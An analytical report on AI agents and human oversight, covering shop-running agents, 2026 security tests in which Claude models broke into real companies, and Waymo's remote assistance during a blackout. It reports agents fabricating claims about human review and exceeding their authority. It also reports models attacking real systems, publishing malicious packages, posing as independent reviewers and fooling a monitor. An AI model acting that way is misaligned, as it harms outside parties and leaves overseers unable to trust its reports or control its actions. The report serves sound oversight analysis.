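Claudius became much better at ordinary business in the second phase, but it remained easy to fool. One employee proposed a contract to buy 400 pounds of onions in January at a fixed price of $0.65 a pound. The customer would buy the onions directly, and the customer and the shop would settle the difference between the fixed price and the market price. If onions had risen to $1.30 a pound, the shop would have owed $260. The financial risk was modest, but US law has banned onion futures since 1958. Claudius was ready to go ahead until another employee mentioned the law.

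Another employee reported shoplifting. Claudius offered to message the thieves, although nobody knew who they were, and then tried to recruit the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. This pay was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

The following cases come from both Anthropic's second report and Andon Labs' safety report, which covers several sites and models.

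| What the agent did or was about to do | What stopped it |
|---|---|
| Resell MacBooks for $5 each to people posing as an Andon Labs employee | A person had to approve the purchase |
| Email MIT about licensing algorithms for a customer with an imaginary $1 million budget | A person reviewed the email and did not send it |
| Honour the $1 Happy Hour orders | After someone questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders |
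| Sign the onion contract | An employee knew the law |
| Hire a guard below the minimum wage | An employee objected in the chat |
| Recognize an employee called Mihir as the company's chief executive | The project's overseers took back control |

Approval gates stopped only the first two. They worked because purchases and outgoing emails are easy to hold, and a reviewer needed no special knowledge to reject these. The onion contract would have been harder to catch, because a reviewer who had never heard of the ban would have seen a small, sensible-looking deal. The shop was lucky that someone in the chat knew about the ban.

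Mihir's brief promotion began as a vote on a name for an AI manager. A colleague claimed, without evidence, that everyone in his part of the organization had voted for "Big Dawg", a name Mihir had suggested, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius accepted the votes and announced that Mihir himself had won the job.

Some of the agents' fabrications were about human oversight. An agent running on GPT-5 told Andon Labs that it used a script to fill an Amazon shopping cart and then waited for a person to press the final button. People did approve purchases, but the script did not exist, and the agent kept describing it after an employee accused it of lying. Another agent, running on the smaller model gpt-oss-20b, said that at least two members of a pricing team reviewed every price change, but nobody was checking prices. When asked who the reviewers were, it made up four names.

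### Seymour Cash, the AI manager

The manager was another Claude agent, which Anthropic named Seymour Cash. It set targets for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Anthropic hoped this would stop Claudius from giving away so much.

Under Cash, the shop's manager, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. On a $20 item, a 20% discount loses $4 of revenue and a full refund loses all $20, so one extra refund cancels out the savings from avoiding five discounts. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started to make money despite Cash's management.

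Cash denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers and approved about eight times as many. Most of the requests could have been reasonable, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that Cash reviewed them poorly, but its other work gives reason to doubt its judgment. It called the onion contract "brilliant". In one message, it also miscalculated the gap between a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20, giving $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

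Anthropic's explanation is that the two agents ran on the same model and shared its weaknesses, including a strong tendency to please. A second reviewer helps most when it makes mistakes in different cases from the first. If two reviewers each miss one bad deal in five and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25, but if they miss the same deals, one in five will still get through.

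The agents also influenced each other. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the two had chatted all night and ended up sending messages about "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs saw similar escalation in its own deployment with an AI chief executive. When its team was slow to handle some refunds, that agent filled its records with warnings of a "nuclear payment" catastrophe and created nearly meaningless tasks. It wrote one of these a little over half an hour into the delay. The agent could not issue the refunds itself, so humans kept control of the payments, but it was useless as a manager until someone replied.

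Unlike the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, Cash saw the other agent's arguments, because its job included discussing business with Claudius. A supervisor that saw only the proposed price, the cost and the delivery date would probably have done better. A supervisor with a separate task, such as checking whether a contract was legal, might also have done better. The model's training may well have covered the onion ban, but Anthropic had told Cash to pursue sales targets.

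Andon Labs also runs AI monitors alongside the shop agents to report obvious misconduct, but to save money it gives each monitor only a short stretch of messages at a time. A monitor can detect that an agent has promised delivery on Friday, for instance, but often not whether the agent placed the order. The company therefore has a reasoning model review longer records afterwards, which can reveal problems that develop slowly but comes too late to prevent them.

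Human supervisors corrected the agents more easily. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking whether its plan was feasible often corrected its behavior. Cash could have sent the same reminders, but it needed them too. Even with regular human intervention, none of Andon Labs' agents had made a meaningful profit by August 2025.

### A boutique and a café in 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs went on to open a larger business, Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique run by an agent called Luna. According to SFist (2026), the company signed a three-year lease and told Luna to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than any in Project Vend. It chose the goods, set the opening hours and hired the staff, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day.

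Some of the old weaknesses remained. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that a customer got a free sweatshirt by offering to make a YouTube video about the shop. Luna refused when a reporter tried the same approach for a candle, so it may have been harder to persuade than Claudius, though two attempts are too few to tell. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records that Luna made false statements and, because of a system error, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. Success reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of a man it had hired. With so few employees, the gap may have had a cause other than sex, but a human employer would want to check before signing the contracts.

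The clearest case of slow failure was Luna's handling of an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, explains that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action under the contract. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

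The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that, to its knowledge, this was the first time "an AI boss has fired a human employee". This overstates Luna's role, because people raised the issue, guided the agent towards an answer and then approved it. Their approval was therefore hardly an independent check on its judgment. The employee still had some protection, since Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

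Luna's memory problem resembles the one Yue suspected in her email agent, except that the rule was still in storage and Luna hadn't looked it up. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says that Luna makes most decisions without human input and asks "the Board" when it runs into a problem. That arrangement works only if the agent recognizes the problem, and an agent that has forgotten a policy has no reason to ask about it.

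Stan reports that the shop had made sales but no profit by August. This is weak evidence against Luna, because many new shops lose money in their first months and the founders had not expected this one to be lucrative.

In Stockholm, Andon Labs opened a café run by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff warned that they would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that by May the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left.

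The pattern from Project Vend therefore appeared again with a newer Claude model and with another company's model. Both agents could do most of the individual tasks of running a business, but they lost track of things that any employee on the premises would have known. Stronger models may do better, and neither business had a similar human-run shop for comparison.

The baristas could laugh at the eggs because Andon Labs bore the cost, but Mona's application for outdoor seating involved other people. According to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*, Mona sent the Swedish police a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen. Anyone at the café could have checked the sketch against the street outside before Mona sent it.

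Andon Labs is nevertheless sceptical of such checks. Its profile in Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* states that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". This may be true for businesses that make thousands of decisions a day, but the company's own practice has been more cautious. In its 2025 report, it planned to keep a person in the loop for high-stakes tool calls until its models and controls were robust enough, and Bernama (2026) reports that its staff would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. To step in, staff have to learn of the decision and recognize what is wrong with it, as the employee who knew about onion futures did.

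## Security tests in which agents entered real systems (2026)

In four security tests in 2026, Claude models entered the computer systems of outside organizations, and nobody noticed at the time. At least two of the intrusions went undiscovered for months. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, mistakenly believing this was true.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July. In September, Anthropic added the fourth and published an alignment assessment, a study of whether the models had behaved as they should.

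### The exercise and the open connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which security specialists also use for training. The tester invents a company, hides secret information called the flag on a machine, and asks the participant to break in and find it. Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs these exercises to learn how capable an attacker the model could be. Anthropic therefore leaves out the safeguards that would normally block an attack, so the exercise is safe only if the model can't reach anything outside it.

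The testing company Irregular built the environments. Anthropic blames the open internet connection on a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the prompts, the model was told that it had no internet access, but not which systems it could attack or where it could look for the flag. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, during which no person sent a message.

### Mistaking the internet for a simulation

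Claude Mythos 5 was assigned to break into a fictional company. It soon found login details in the exercise that also gave it access to the real internet. It then planned to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, expecting the fictional company to install it. Opening a PyPI account required an email address, and the model took hundreds of actions trying to get one. At one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

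When PyPI's bot protection got in the way, the model wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It next wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an actual attack and not acceptable, but then concluded, for poor reasons, that it was probably in a simulation. It did not recognize the genuine authorities that vouched for the websites' identities, and it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. Because a model's training data ends at some point, it can mistake the current date for an invented future one.

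PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked login details, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. In its reasoning, the model described the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise.

An unreleased research model checked more carefully whether it was on the real internet. Its target machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours, in the middle of the task, and the model reached the internet while searching for the machine. The security certificates were genuine, but some replies seemed too fast, so the model decided that it was inside a sealed replica. It mistook neighboring machines for other competitors' targets and broke into one that belonged to an unrelated company. It eventually recognized the company as real, declared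 it out of scope and stopped.

The model may have stopped by chance. When Anthropic restarted it repeatedly from the same point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the runs.

### Treating a real company as part of the exercise

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it discovered a real company with almost the same name. It wrote that the website and its 433 users were real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site. It downloaded user data and deleted an account. Three other runs of the test attacked the same company.

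Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet* comments that an agent can mistake ability for permission, which fits this case well. Anthropic later inserted questions into copies of the transcript. The model answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorized to access the system. When asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that the authorization did not cover such a system. But when Anthropic replayed key moments without inserting questions, the model questioned ownership or authorization in only 1.5% of the runs.

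The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. After accidentally cutting off its own target machine, the model determined that the task was impossible and at first tried to stop, using a command to end the test. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its harness. The model tried to stop seven more times during the run.

Meanwhile, the model looked for other routes to the flag and found an outside party's machine. It briefly considered that the machines it could see might be unrelated to the exercise, but went on to change the system's settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model reached its token limit.

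### How Anthropic found out

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July, and it stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July. The two organizations it managed to reach had not detected the incidents.

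The review missed the Opus 4.6 case, which dated from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic had the evidence in its records throughout. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk tests, a few of them live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

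### Authorization under a false description

Anthropic had authorized its models to attack an invented company. The instruction to find the flag by any route was reasonable as long as every route stayed inside the exercise. When some routes led outside it, the instruction seemed to permit attacks on real companies as well.

"You do not have internet access" describes the model's environment but does not forbid it from going online. No prohibition is needed if the statement is true, but if it is false, the model has no rule about using the connection it finds. The statement also gives the model a reason to conclude that anything that looks like the internet is a copy. "You should not access the internet" still applies when somebody has left a connection open.

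Lemkin could have authorized Replit's agent to delete his database because he owned it, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular could authorize anyone to enter a stranger's system. To conclude that it had permission, Opus 4.7 therefore had to read its prompt broadly and also assume that the real company had an arrangement with the organizers. Its only evidence for that arrangement was a name and a working connection.

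Grigorev also gave his approval under a false belief, but a list of the resources due for deletion would have corrected it. In these tests, the operators and the models both worked from the mistaken assumption that the environment was sealed. The operators therefore did not watch closely, and the models relied on the prompt without checking their authority.

An ordinary approval prompt might not have helped, because a supervisor who believed the network was sealed could have assumed that a request to publish on PyPI was part of the simulation. One of Anthropic's AI monitors made a similar mistake when the company ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. An alert that traffic was leaving the test environment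 would have been harder to dismiss, because it would have directly contradicted the supervisor's belief that the network was sealed.

### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. Its main evidence was that the models kept describing their surroundings as a simulation. In September, it withdrew that judgment and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

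It now finds two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were later shown the results of the original model's actions one at a time, and judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model's output had clearly identified a system as real after only 1% of its actions.

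Anthropic also edited the transcripts, restarted the models from the edited points, and counted how often they continued the attack. Evidence that the attack was unauthorized changed how often Opus 4.7 continued, but evidence that the target was real made almost no difference.

| What Anthropic added to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Runs in which the model still acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
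| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Mythos 5 was harder to deter. Clues that the internet was real, placed just before it committed to the upload, raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, with or without the clues. Only telling it explicitly that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload in 22% of runs.

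A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing in the prompt, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. The reminder was still in the prompt in those runs, whereas Yue suspected that her agent had lost her instruction through compaction.

These experiments are better evidence than the models' own explanations because they compare what a model does under different conditions. They are limited, though, because Anthropic restarted the models in the middle of runs that were already going wrong and relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results. Anthropic also used tools that try to read a model's internal state. These gave weak hints, which Anthropic treats as inconclusive, that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down.

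In these four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal their actions. In July the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own test of Mythos 5. According to the institute's report, excerpted in Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), the model used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for its malicious code.

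Even in the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic told it that the operators would not read the answer, compared with 13% otherwise. This is a reason not to accept its reassurances without checking them, though it isn't concealment of its actions. Outside scrutiny also matters because Anthropic is assessing its own product. The company has agreed to give METR access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation.

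### Meta and Google

Irregular's tests had also given other companies' models access to the internet. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's systems, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* relays a report that the model also changed the company's internal systems. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, calls Meta's statement brief and vague. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

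Google's case became public only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, again during tests by Irregular. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of this at the end of July. Google confirmed the story on 18 September. In the Journal's account, which Willison quotes, Google said that Gemini had done no harm and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Google therefore saw no need to disclose the intrusions publicly.

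If that account is right, Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7, although it stopped only after entering the systems. Outsiders cannot check the account without the transcripts. The absence of harm is also a weak reason for silence, because Gemini was not authorized to enter those systems.

Moon (2026) attributes the Gemini case to a misconfiguration, although the article's headline, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, suggests a breakout. Claude, Gemini and Meta's model all used a connection that somebody had left open. OpenAI's models did break out, exploiting a previously unknown flaw before they attacked Hugging Face.

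### Human error and the agents' conduct

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the Claude incidents a problem in the supply chain for tests "rather than four independent model failures". The shared supplier, Irregular, is strong evidence of a supply-chain problem. OpenAI has reported another Irregular test in which a fictional target shared its name with a real website and the model attacked the real one, much as Opus 4.7 did. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed.

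The open connection explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after calling its target real, or why Mythos 5 dismissed its own correct observation. The UK test shows that such conduct does not depend on a misconfiguration, because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access.

Both explanations therefore apply, because each intrusion required failures in both the network setup and the model's conduct. A sealed network alone would have prevented every one of Anthropic's incidents. A model that stopped at the first good evidence of a real company would have prevented most of the harm, even on a badly set up network. Testers can fix the network much sooner than developers can fix the models, but an agent in ordinary use normally needs some access to real systems, so its conduct matters there as well.

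The test designers were also partly responsible for the models' failure to stop and ask. No one was available to answer questions during the runs. When Anthropic edited the research model's instructions to let it give up without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of learning that its target was down. Opus 4.6 had a way to give up, but it did not work. These models might never have attacked an outsider if giving up had been a real option.

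Mythos 5's actions are harder to excuse, but a choice Anthropic made in training it probably contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions. It gave one version tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded it only for accepting failure. It trained the other without those tasks and penalized it for unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. The employees' preference resembles that of users who switch off approval prompts, because in both cases an agent that interrupts less is more pleasant to work with until it fails to ask when it should.

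### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and has since resumed them under new rules. Testers must verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and prompts must state which systems are in scope. Anthropic wants these limits written as instructions instead of claims about the environment. This wording corrects the fault in the original prompts, but the experiment with reminders suggests that one line at the start of a 30-hour run may not be enough. A clear limit from the beginning might make a model less likely to start in the wrong direction, but that experiment did not test this.

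Testers must also confirm that a challenge is solvable, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for other routes. Checking beforehand would not have caught the case where the Opus 4.6 version itself disabled the machine, and might have missed the machine that shut down after 24 hours. In those cases, the agent needed a working way to end the test.

For its own tests, Anthropic has added a monitor that blocks an action if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person. This is the most useful of the changes for human authorization, because operators learn that their description of the situation is wrong while they can still act. Newer Claude models attack outsiders less often in simulated versions of the tests, but they have not stopped.

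### Official inquiries

On 7 August, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta requesting the model's full instructions and asking whether its task was solvable and whether staff had monitored the test live, with answers due by 7 September (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). These are the right questions for judging how far the setup contributed. Her statement that the models acted "without specific tasking direction" is less accurate, because a capture-the-flag exercise is an instruction to attack something, although the models had no instruction to attack those companies.

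The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models, has sent requests for information to Anthropic and OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

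As of 6 December, the EU was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December, though *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the decision may slip into January. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

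Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these tests. Some argue that an exemption for research covers them. If they are right, the Act would not apply, even though developers run the tests with a model's usual safeguards removed.

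## Waymo's driverless cars in the San Francisco power cut (December 2025)

A Waymo driverless taxi can send a question to remote staff whenever its software is unsure, and it normally gets an answer within seconds. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, and the cars sent more questions than the staff could handle. Many cars stopped in the road to wait for answers, and one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

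### From noon to eight in the evening

Fortune (2025) reports that a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the software sometimes sends a person a request to confirm that the car should go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that a car waits until someone answers such a request. The confirmation is therefore an approval gate, and the cars did not bypass it.

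The times below come from Waymo's filing and from the city's reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
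| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a stalled Waymo car on the way |
| 5:32 | Firefighters set out for a working fire, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Reports peaked after the suspension because refusing new passengers did not move cars that were already stuck, and Waymo let rides in progress continue. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company told city supervisors that it suspended service around the time it became clear that the utility's repair estimates were too optimistic.

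Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, and over 96% of all stops ended when the car drove on. People had to retrieve the cars that stayed stopped, between 62 and 64 of them depending on the source.

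These figures don't show how badly the cars obstructed traffic, because they count a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked the road. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company had earlier withheld the number of stops as a trade secret. It released that number three weeks later.

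The city's records are incomplete too, because its staff were busy with the emergency. The records list 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline, so the same overload delayed both the cars and the people trying to get them out of the way. Waymo had some warning of this weakness in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

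### How remote assistance works

Waymo described its system in a February 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026). When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a specific question to a remote assistant trained in that kind of request. Some questions are as simple as whether the car is clean. Others concern the road, and the assistant may suggest a path around an obstacle.

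The software does all the steering and braking. It keeps monitoring the road while it waits for a human assistant to answer a question, and it resolves most questions before anyone answers. It can also reject the assistant's suggestion. In one of Waymo's demonstrations, the car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. After answering, the assistant returns to a shared pool and takes a request from another car.

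Nobody watches each car continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half work in the United States and half in the Philippines. Waymo says it has never used remote drivers. Its closest equivalent is a tool, which it had used only in training, for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph.

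The safety engineer Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the remote assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", though they do not fully operate the cars. Whether they count as drivers may affect what licence they need, but whether the car will act without them matters more for authorization. A car that had sent a request about a dark signal stayed where it was, so the assistant decided whether it crossed, even though the software did the driving.

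An assistant's mistake can also lead a car to move when it should stay stopped. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a query to an assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the assistant wrongly answered "No". The car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Several other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

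The Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites this case to question the industry's assurance that its cars ignore dangerous advice. The criticism is fair, because a car's software requests advice when it is uncertain, and so will often lack a firm enough assessment to reject a wrong answer.

### An invented example of a surge

Markey asked seven companies how often their cars need remote help, and all of them refused to say, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request every ten hours, and 20 assistants can each answer 12 requests an hour. The cars send 100 requests an hour, and the assistants can answer 240.

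If the cars run into difficulties independently, this margin is generous. The hourly number of requests will be between about 80 and 120 roughly 95% of the time. A manager looking at months of such records might conclude that the company had too many assistants.

Now suppose that a power cut makes every car send requests twenty times as often.

| | Ordinary hour | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from each car | 0.1 | 2 |
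| Requests from all cars | 100 | 2,000 |
| Requests the staff can answer | 240 | 240 |
| Assistants needed | 9 | 167 |

At first, about 33 requests arrive each minute and the assistants answer four. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue levels off when only 120 cars are still moving. Those cars send 240 requests an hour, which is as many as the assistants answer. The other 880 are standing still, and each waits an average of 3 hours and 40 minutes. This assumes that no car resolves its own question and that the company takes none off the road.

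The staff could handle a thousand unrelated problems spread over many hours, but they couldn't keep up when one problem affected every car at once. The cars run the same software, so a situation that confuses one will probably confuse many. Human drivers also make mistakes at dark traffic lights, but they don't all have to wait for the same 20 people. Other agents could cause a similar queue, for example if a cloud service failed and thousands of coding agents asked staff at the company using them how to proceed. Approval fatigue is a separate limit because it affects how carefully people answer.

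Stalled cars can also cause traffic jams that other cars have trouble handling, which leads to more requests. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society published a legal scholar's observation that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then need to free one particular car before the rest can move. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may tell a car to go while the one in front of it is still waiting.

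### Could Waymo have prevented the jam?

Koopman told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. That is mostly right, since the cars were following their design and Waymo could have taken them off the road earlier. Nearly six hours passed between the first dark signals and the suspension, although Waymo says the cars had no notable trouble with those signals until about 5 p.m.

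But having cars wait in the road was also a design choice. Waymo says a car that loses its connection to the assistants can look for a safe place to pull over. It blames the delays on the backlog of requests, though the power cut also affected cellular networks, according to the first Axios report. A car could treat a long-overdue answer like a lost connection and pull over, but Waymo doesn't mention such a rule in either of its accounts of the power cut. The rule might have cleared some junctions, though a car stuck in gridlock would have had nowhere to go.

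At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on assistants in the Philippines during an emergency. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that their location had made no difference. He is probably right about this incident. A signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and an overseas assistant, compared with 150 within the United States, and the extra tenth of a second is trivial when cars are waiting for minutes. The number of assistants mattered far more, but Waymo would not say how many it had added.

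### More discretion for the cars

Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars. After the power cut, it updated the whole fleet so that cars with information about an outage would cross intersections with dark signals "more decisively". It can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there send fewer requests about traffic lights.

The remedy therefore gives the cars more discretion. In the invented example, a 90% cut in requests would reduce the surge from 2,000 an hour to 200, which the original 20 assistants could handle. Handling the full surge would instead take more than eight times as many assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

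This seems reasonable for dark traffic lights, because drivers already have a rule for them and the cars had followed it thousands of times. But police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions during the power cut, and a car that requests confirmation less often has to recognize such exceptions by itself. Waymo gave the commission no figures comparing the safety of crossings with and without human confirmation.

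Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about failed signals. If managers act on it quickly, they can suspend service before the queue becomes too long. This lets them make one decision about the whole fleet even when they can't make hundreds about individual junctions.

The city wanted its "avoid the area" messages to go directly into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to this at the hearing. A state law requires operators, by 1 July 2026, to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. That should help with individual cars if the company has enough people both to answer the phone and to move the cars.

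The update for power cuts does not prepare the cars for other unusual events. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes gridlock involving Waymo cars during the city's Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor then asked for state standards covering emergencies and major events. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that by August, Waymo was expanding to 15 US cities and its cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared for.

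### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Waiting for a person would have been the better choice in an earlier San Francisco case. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the two companies' boards and reported in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and lost track of the woman. The car then tried to pull over, a normal way to clear the road after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

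According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have known that there had been some kind of impact and would have checked before driving on. One of the car's cameras had a view of the woman's legs. A remote assistant looking at that view could probably have prevented the dragging, but the car did not need anyone's approval to pull over.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had tried to show officials the full video but had not told them about the dragging, even when connection problems made the video hard to watch. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal safety penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine for incomplete reporting. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and moved Cruise's technical work into driver assistance for its own cars.

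The NTSB reports that in a more recent collision, in Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked, struck a student, and then stopped in its lane. A remote assistant called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb. The student reported minor injuries. This response was better than Cruise's, but according to Waymo's letter, its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without a person's confirmation. Safety therefore still depends on the software recognizing what the car has hit and, if it is a person, where they are.

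The Cruise and Waymo failures call for different rules about waiting. After an unexplained impact, a car should usually stay still until someone has checked around it, because moving could injure a person underneath. But a car that stays still in the middle of a junction during a power cut can block an ambulance.

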